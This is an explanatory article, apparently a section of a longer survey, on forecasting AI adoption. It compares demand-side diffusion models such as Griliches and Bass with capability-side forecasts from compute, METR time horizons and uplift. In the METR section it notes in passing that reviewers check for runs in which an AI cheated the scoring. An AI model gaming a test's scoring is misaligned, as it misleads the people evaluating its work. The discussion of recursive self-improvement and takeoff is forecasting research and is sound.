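# Forecasting AI adoption: demand-side and capability-side models

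## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of model

Forecasts of AI adoption estimate when people and organisations will use AI widely, how heavily they will use it, and how this will affect work and economic output. Forecasters use two kinds of model. Capability-side models extend trends in what AI systems can do. Demand-side models are based on what people and firms will pay for, what slows them down, and how fast earlier technologies such as electricity and the computer spread.

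The two approaches can give results that seem hard to reconcile. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A month earlier, only about a quarter of American businesses had reported any use of AI in the previous two weeks, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use can also be light where it exists. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in four countries used AI themselves for an average of an hour and a half a week.

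The forecast and the surveys can both be right, because the forecast is about what some AI system will be able to do and the surveys are about what ordinary firms have been doing lately. AI that can do any office job could exist at the end of 2027 while most offices have changed very little, because several things have to happen before such AI changes an office, and each takes time. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about how long these steps will take.

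### From capability to economic effect

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe "a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact" in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and divide it into four stages. Narayanan's lecture slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each stage with a measure: benchmarks for capabilities, trials of how much a tool speeds people up for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. A slightly finer division has six steps: capability, product, deployment, adoption, deeper use with reorganisation, and economic effect. Contract review in a law firm shows how these steps differ.

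Contract review is the work of reading an agreement clause by clause to find terms that could hurt the client. **Capability** is how much of this work an AI system can do under test conditions. *ContractEval* (2025), for example, tests 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which leading models were at least as accurate as junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, and took less time. The cheapest system in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) handled a contract for about two hundredths of a cent at 77% accuracy, and a model about five percentage points more accurate cost roughly six times as much.

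A good test score does not establish how useful a system will be at work. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. He also distinguishes capability from reliability. A system that finds the dangerous clause in most contracts is capable but not fully reliable, so a lawyer who answers to the client for every contract still has to check its work.

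The **product** is the software around the model. It has to accept the firm's documents, keep them confidential and show the lawyer which clause a warning refers to. *A Few Good Clauses* lists further concerns for firms that use a model through another company's servers: control of data, security review, unpredictable costs, and whether the same version of the model will remain available. It also lists the cost of large models at scale as an obstacle, so the tiny sums above may not be typical.

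**Deployment** means making a capability available to users in a product or service. For software this now takes almost no time, and a new chatbot feature can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. Earlier technologies took longer. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to get cheaper and connections to get faster, and they learned as they waited. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that "deployment is not diffusion" and gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, because the obstacle had been in the product rather than in access to the capability.

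**Adoption** is a person or organisation starting to use a technology. In a law firm, one can adopt it without the other. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) describes an autumn 2025 survey in which nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI for work, yet most firms had no formal AI policy or training. The survey came from 8am, a seller of legal software, and its respondents may be keener on AI than legal professionals in general. Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for law firm leaders* reports that 34% of law firm professionals use AI tools that their firm has not authorised. A survey of lawyers would count a firm where this happens as having adopted AI, but a survey of managing partners might not. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, records the same mismatch across the American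 economy. Some workers use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it in their tasks.

**Intensity of use** is how much an adopter uses the technology, which analysts can measure in hours, share of tasks, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). **Diffusion** is the spread of use through a population over time, in depth as well as in number of users. Either can rise without the other. In the survey behind Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the share of law firm attorneys who use AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year, but most of that use was still for "surface level" tasks such as summarising documents.

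Deeper adoption usually means reorganisation. Suppose a contract review that took ten hours now takes two. A firm that bills by the hour loses eight hours of revenue unless it moves to a fixed price or finds other work. It must also decide who checks the AI's output, and how junior lawyers will learn judgment if they no longer do the routine reading. Clients seem to be ahead of firms on pricing. Thomson Reuters, which itself sells AI tools to lawyers, found that 71% of in-house lawyers expect outside firms to change how they charge as AI use grows, but only 28% of firms have made any change.

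The last step, **economic effect**, can fail even when all the others succeed. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as contracts and briefs, from the outcomes clients want, such as a deal closed on good terms. AI makes outputs cheaper, but lawyers on both sides have it and can always add another provision or demand another disclosure, so they may produce more paper for the same deal. Someone must then read it, or at least understand what the client is about to sign, and people read no faster than before. The paper cites the precedent of discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties exchange documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but the volume of documents grew. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages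 for every page that reached a trial.

Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is thin, and their argument does not apply to all legal work. Writing a will, for example, involves no opposing side. Lawyers who serve individuals and small businesses also spend much of the day finding clients and chasing payment, and AI could lower their costs by taking over those tasks without doing any legal work. In 2025, law firms' spending on technology grew by 9.7% and their billable hours by 2.5%, according to an industry report covered in LawNext's *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026). Either an arms race or a busy year for deals would produce that pattern.

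Slow adoption may also hold back capability. Narayanan argues that AI developers have largely exhausted what their systems can learn from the internet, and that further learning has to come from use in the world, as it did over decades with self-driving cars. How much this matters depends on the field. A contract tool may need lawyers' corrections to improve, whereas a system that proves theorems can check its own answers.

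Contract review is one use among thousands. Economists call a technology **general-purpose** when people use it across most of the economy, when it keeps improving, and when it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. It lit streets and drove factory machines, and inventors later used it to build the refrigerator and the radio. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class. A technology of this sort has no single date of adoption, because each use has its own chain, with different products to build and different rules and habits to change. For example, programmers may be far along in adopting AI while courts have barely started.

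Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that the barriers to AI adoption lie largely outside the technology, in regulation, organisation and habit, so better models will not remove them. This is more convincing for some barriers than for others. A more capable AI cannot remove a licensing law, but it might do much of the work of connecting a tool to a firm's document system and retraining its staff, if that is what slows the firm down.

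### Two kinds of model

A **capability-side model** bases its forecast on what AI systems can do. It extrapolates from computing power, benchmarks, or measures such as *time horizon* and *uplift*. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. A **demand-side model** bases its forecast on the decisions of users and institutions to adopt AI.

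| | Capability-side model | Demand-side model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, benchmark scores, time horizon, uplift | Numbers of users, prices, benefits, costs of switching, rules, the record of earlier technologies |
| Outputs | The date at which AI reaches a stated ability | The share of people or firms using AI by a given date, their intensity of use, the effect on spending or output |
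| Characteristic errors | Takes ability for use and dates the effects too early; trusts tests that differ from the real job | Assumes that AI will stay much as it is, or spread like an older technology, and dates the effects too late; takes early curiosity for lasting use |

A capability-side forecaster might see models match junior lawyers on a test and predict that law firms will stop hiring junior lawyers within two years, without accounting for billing or liability. A demand-side forecaster might fit a curve to the uptake of earlier legal software and fail to anticipate a system that handles a whole negotiation.

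"Demand" here covers willingness to pay, but also frictions and institutions, some of which an economist would classify as supply. A demand-side model has to account for these because people may badly want a service and still not get it. In New York, for example, Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in debt collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, though many of the claims against them have no merit. These defendants clearly need cheap help. But when the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the state's response form, it had to go to court over rules against practising law without a licence, and an appeals court struck down the protection it had won. An AI tool that gave the same help would face the same legal uncertainty.

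Many models mix the two kinds. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that mainly forecasts the arrival date of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The first version used time horizon to set the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) that such a system would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They have since added two other ways to set the compute threshold. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses the uplift that engineers at AI companies get from AI. Revenue depends on what customers choose to pay, so this capability model now uses evidence about demand. Demand-side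 work also draws on evidence about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard of AI agents into a warning system for capability thresholds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they regard reaching such thresholds as necessary, though not always sufficient, for large effects in a field.

### Timelines and takeoff

A **timeline** is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, and that date depends heavily on the milestone chosen. Lifland and colleagues forecast one date for when a company would choose AI systems as researchers over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, and another for when AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Neither milestone involves customers, so a timeline for adoption would need a different one, such as the year in which half of all law firms let AI make the first review of every contract. That year could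 come long after AI had become good enough to do the reviews.

Writers use **takeoff** for two kinds of rapid change. In the capability sense, it is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, use it this way for the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their scenario placed that whole period within 2027. In the economic sense, takeoff is a sharp and lasting rise in the growth rate of output. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years; at 30% it would double in under three.

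A takeoff in AI capability and faster economic growth could each happen without the other, at least for a while. AI companies use their own models in their research, which is called internal deployment, and a model that designed its successors could set off a takeoff before any law firm had changed how it handles contracts. Faster growth across the economy also depends on firms adopting AI and changing how they work. It could begin without superintelligence, if firms gradually learned to make much better use of the AI they already had. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. In a footnote in AI as Normal Technology, they allow that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

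## Forecasting from compute and benchmarks

A capability-side forecaster picks a measure of AI that grows at a fairly steady rate, guesses the value it must reach for some milestone, and calculates when the measure will reach that value. The first such forecasters measured computing power and based the threshold on the human brain. Later forecasters have used test results and, most recently, how much AI speeds up programmers. Forecasters have agreed more easily on growth rates than on thresholds, which nobody can observe until the milestone arrives.

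### The brain as a yardstick

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match the human brain. He compared the retina with computer programs that process images in a similar way, then scaled up the result to the whole brain. Because computers were improving at a regular pace, he could convert the estimate into a date. He predicted 2010, then in 1999 revised it to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used much the same reasoning and predicted the late 2020s.

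A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without trained software, so Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute the training would take. The simplest calculation treats a human life as the training run. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of about thirty has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, then that person's learning took about 10²⁴ operations. This could be far too low, because a baby's brain is already the product of evolution. Cotra estimated that repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most of the weight to figures in between, based on estimates of how much data a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need.

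Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could afford, given falling prices and rising budgets, and allowed for better algorithms, which give the same result for fewer operations. If E is the present value of this effective compute, g the factor by which it grows each year, and R the requirement, the wait in years is

T = log(R / E) / log(g)

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each extra factor of ten in the training compute requirement would push the forecast back a year. Cotra's lowest and highest biological anchors for that requirement were seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the report gave a wide spread of dates, with a median of 2050. Better data on chips or budgets could not narrow the spread much, because most of it came from uncertainty about the requirement. Engineers might find ways to train a system with far less compute than biology suggests, or current methods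 might lack something that no amount of compute can supply.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Bio Anchors has one threshold, and algorithms improve at a rate the forecaster sets in advance. In practice, AI will take over some tasks long before others, and some of the early ones may be in AI research, which could change the rate of improvement. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes both effects.

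Davidson divided the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks. Suppose automating all of them takes ten thousand times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, going from 20% to 100% would take four years. But by the time AI does 20% of the tasks, it is already speeding up research, so effective compute grows faster and AI can take on more tasks sooner. The stronger this feedback is, the more it shortens the four years.

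The model handles the feedback with a device from growth economics, in which each further improvement takes more research than the last. A simple version is

growth rate of software efficiency = k × Rᵃ / Sᵇ

where S is the efficiency already reached, R is research effort, and k, a and b are constants. A larger b means that good ideas run out faster. Once AI does all the research, R grows along with S, and the growth rate changes in proportion to S raised to the power a − b. If a is larger than b, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. If a is smaller, it slows down.

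Davidson's more recent essay, *Updates from METR report* (2026), splits the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Sceptics doubt the second link most, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million AI researchers with no spare chips would spend most of their time waiting to run them. Davidson thinks recent evidence from Anthropic rules out the strictest versions of this objection but leaves open the possibility that compute becomes a bottleneck later.

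With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do all the tasks. Compute has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than those settings assumed, and the same model with newer inputs gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later used a similar mechanism in GATE, its model of the whole economy.

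### METR's time horizon

By 2025, AI systems could do enough real programming for forecasters to extrapolate from their performance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The measure is appealing because it is expressed in human working time. A law firm or a software company knows what an afternoon's work is, but can't easily tell what a test score of 71% means for its business.

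METR first times people doing the tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

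Each AI then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b is 1 and a sixteenth when b is 0.5. A small change in the slope therefore makes a large difference to any forecast that requires reliability. METR (2026) warns that results on very easy tasks have too much influence on this slope. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

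A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

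The figures rose quickly after that. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January, METR had more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31, but had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026).

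METR's original data showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The Newsroom America article covers METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the old suite. Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential.

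### Extending the curve

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Applying the formula to Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon in November 2025 gives a horizon at the end of 2026, thirteen months later, of about 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months and about 48 hours if it is four. In January 2026, the median forecast for the end of the year from Cotra, who now works at METR, was 24 hours, but by March she considered this much too low.

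The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to account for people's failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because an error that scales all the human times equally changes the horizons but not the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

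Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains, and some of the past growth in the horizon overstates how much the models improved. Outside that range, the relation is close to a straight line, so this is less of a concern when extrapolating from horizons of several hours.

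Many forecasters expect the curve to steepen. One reason is that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The extra skill needed to go from one-year to two-year tasks may also be small compared with the step from one hour to two. Finally, AI that helps with AI research could speed up the trend.

A simple way to steepen the curve is to make each doubling take a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes time d, the horizon becomes infinite after d / (1 − q). For example, if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, this happens after 40 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, a horizon that started at twelve hours would have grown about a thousandfold by then, to roughly six years of full-time work.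 Lifland and colleagues call the disagreement over which curve to use a major weakness of time-horizon forecasts, because it leads to vastly different dates. When METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. However, those models all had short horizons, and the argument for steepening mostly concerns long ones.

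### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model, released in December 2025, combines a benchmark trend with the kind of feedback Davidson modeled. It extrapolates the time horizon over effective compute rather than calendar time, so a shortage of chips or money slows the forecast growth and automated research speeds it up.

The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, when a company can write and run experiments much faster but people still choose which ones to run. The forecasters call this skill "research taste", which means setting a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in taste as well as coding, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers.

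In the third stage, AI improves itself. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Extra coding skill helps less and less at this stage because the company has limited compute for experiments. The forecasters run the model many times with different draws for the uncertain inputs. In some runs, superintelligence arrives within months of the start of the third stage, and in others, progress stalls until more compute is available.

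All three stages depend on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and to set this from the time horizon, forecasters have to decide what horizon is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, originally required an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Three years is about 1.6 doublings more than one year, so at four months per doubling, this change alone made the forecast about six months earlier. Together with newer data and a faster doubling time, it moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, a colleague on the project, moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

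Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses a lower threshold for a less demanding milestone. It takes month-long tasks at 80% reliability as the point where automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. If task length doubles every 170 days, that point was four years away in August 2025. One month and three years differ by a factor of 36, or about five doublings, and no experiment has yet shown where in that range coding without human engineers becomes possible.

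### Working out a date from uplift

The threshold for uplift is easier to reason about, because if AI makes a company's engineers twenty times as fast, the engineers' own contribution must be small. Lifland and colleagues added uplift to the model in August 2026, along with revenue.

Their simplest version has three inputs and needs no benchmark. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U₀ today, must reach U₁, and its excess doubles every d months, the wait is

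T = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
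|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today 4 instead of 2 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Threshold 32 instead of 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |

The threshold is the hardest input to know, but it matters least because it enters through a logarithm. Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence on it is poor. A METR experiment with open-source developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while the average in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey was 4.

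Both numbers have a known bias. METR (2026) paid developers $50 an hour and compared tasks done with and without AI, but 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part. The experiment therefore missed the work where AI helps most. Anthropic's employees were estimating their own speed with their employer's product. People tend to be bad at this, and Lifland and colleagues expect them to overestimate.

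The doubling time also comes largely from those surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 at the start of a seven-month period and 4 at the end, so the excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the company's newest model was well above the company's long-run trend. If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the surveys would distort the level of uplift more than its growth, but if employees became more enthusiastic over the period, both would be distorted. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly to accommodate colleagues who felt that things were moving more slowly.

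The full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks. It also calculates the uplift of an Automated Coder instead of assuming it, and the median result is 32. In August the forecasters' overall medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070. For these dates, all three assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

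Kokotajlo got similar dates from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have leaned towards what they already believed.

In November, Lifland and colleagues replaced the August dates with earlier ones after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by far more than the model had led them to expect.

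### Do benchmarks measure real work?

METR acknowledges that ordinary work is messier than its tasks, which are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can score. Someone new to a project could start on them at once, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. A colleague who knows the code may be much faster. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

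The new tasks in the November update support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no automatic way to judge whether a research question is good.

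In the same week, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% reliability, the estimate for the same models was 33 times the horizon OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about twelve minutes.

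The result looks dramatic largely because it uses an 80% reliability threshold. OpenAI also reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, so the internal horizon at 50% reliability is probably a couple of hours. Naam's critics have objected that the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies with published data, and that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. Impossible tasks especially distort estimates at high reliability, because if one task in ten cannot be done, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

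Even a 33-fold gap might only delay the forecast milestones. It is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, the milestones would come about 20 months later than the benchmarks imply. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast. However, four months of data from one company is weak evidence, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled over a period that includes those months.

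### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Epoch AI's essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* raises a different objection, to forecasts that extrapolate from current uses of AI. These forecasts leave out tasks that AI cannot yet do, which may have the largest effects. In 2018, even a careful projection from existing commercial uses, such as translation, advertising and product recommendations, would have missed AI that writes software.

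The argument is a good reason to distrust low estimates of AI's effects that start from a list of current uses. It is less useful for predicting dates, because a forecaster can know that AI will one day do a task without knowing whether that will happen in 2028 or 2048, and past performance on other tasks is only indirect evidence. Benchmarks have a similar limitation, since METR can only measure tasks that it has managed to write and score. Brain anchors avoid this limitation because a brain can already do all the tasks, but Cotra's estimates from them span seventeen factors of ten.

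The AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do the missing tasks. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as capability grows, and the forecasters set the top of that curve above 100% so that AI reaches every task at some finite level of capability. If the top were exactly 100%, people would always remain better at a few important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. They are probably right that no coding task is permanently beyond AI. But the date of the Automated Coder depends on when AI can do the last few tasks, and the uplift that engineers get today comes from the tasks that were easiest for AI.

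## Forecasting from adoption curves

Unlike AI's time horizon, which can keep doubling for years, the share of businesses that use AI cannot pass 100%, so demand-side forecasters tend to extrapolate S-shaped curves rather than exponential ones. Few people adopt a new technology at first, then many do within a short time, and growth slows as adoption nears its ceiling, the share of the population that will use the technology in the long run. Forecasters can fit such a curve to the early years to predict later adoption, but the early years contain very little information about the ceiling.

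### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

The classic study of adoption curves is about seed. Hybrid corn yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the varieties American farmers had planted before, and they began to use it on a commercial scale in the early 1930s. Farmers in Iowa switched early and quickly, while farmers in Alabama switched late and slowly. To find out why, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and crop district:

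P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the slope, and a sets the starting date. The curve is steepest when P is half of K. With a slope of 1, an area takes about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight.

Griliches reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell most. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948.

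The slope depended on how much farmers stood to gain. A 20% improvement adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only four on land that yields 20, and farmers with better land and more acres of corn switched faster. The ceilings also depended on the gain. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land, the share had settled at 30 to 60%.

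Rural sociologists objected that Griliches had neglected education, habit and social contacts. He replied that these affected profitability too, and admitted that the two explanations were hard to separate, because poor farmers tended to live where corn grew poorly. A more serious limitation for forecasters is that he estimated most of his curves when they were nearly complete, so he could explain why Iowa's ceiling was higher than western Kansas's without having to predict either from the first few years.

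### Imitation or thresholds

Profit explains why Iowa moved faster than Alabama, but not why Iowa's farmers didn't all switch in the first year. One answer is that they doubted the new seed until they had seen it work for others. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield built this idea into a model of how firms imitate each other. Suppose that potential adopters meet at random, and that those who have not adopted may do so after meeting someone who has. New adoption is then proportional to the number of such meetings:

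dP/dt = bP(1 − P)

The solution is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to spread the news, and slow at the end because few people are left to hear it. Mansfield found that the model was a good fit for data on how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations. More profitable innovations spread faster, as they had in Griliches's study.

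The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes a different mechanism, which he had worked out from the spread of the mechanical reaper in the nineteenth-century Midwest. A reaper cost the same for a small farm as for a large one but saved the small farm less labour, so a well-informed farmer was right not to buy one if his farm was below a break-even size. That size fell as wages rose relative to the cost of the machine and as the machine improved, and smaller farms then bought reapers.

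This threshold model can also produce a logistic curve. Suppose the share of farms larger than z is 1 / (1 + (z/s)^γ), where s is the median size and a higher γ means that farms are more alike. If the break-even size starts at z₀ and falls at a steady rate λ, the share of farms with a reaper is

D(t) = 1 / (1 + (z₀/s)^γ × e^(−γλt))

The slope of this curve is γλ. A steep slope could mean that the machine is getting cheaper quickly or that farms are similar in size. It does not measure how profitable the machine is.

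Both mechanisms produce the same curve, so adoption data alone cannot show which one is operating, but they lead to different forecasts. If people are imitating each other, adoption will continue even if the technology never improves again. If they are waiting for price and quality to reach a threshold, adoption will stop when these stop improving, so forecasting AI adoption will first require forecasting AI's price and quality.

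Each month, the payments company Ramp publishes the share of its business customers that pay for AI. When this share stayed flat at 45% in November 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* gave two ways that fast growth could resume: models could improve, or early adopters could find the best uses and the rest of the market could follow. Ramp thought both were likely, but the second more so, because adoption was still rising in industries that had started slowly, such as retail and construction.

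The price of AI models is probably not the threshold that keeps most remaining firms from adopting AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell by 41% from its March 2026 peak, yet growth in the number of adopters was slowing in August. Part of that fall came from customers choosing cheaper models. But most firms spend little anyway. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month in October, as Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). If there is a threshold, it is more likely to be the cost of making AI useful.

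### The Bass model

In Mansfield's equation, a technology that nobody has adopted will never spread. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, added a term for people who adopt without waiting for others. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models that have grown out of his equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The coefficient p measures how readily people adopt on their own, and q how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. With p at zero, this is Mansfield's equation again. New adoption peaks when F reaches 1/2 − p/(2q), which happens at

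t* = ln(q / p) / (p + q)

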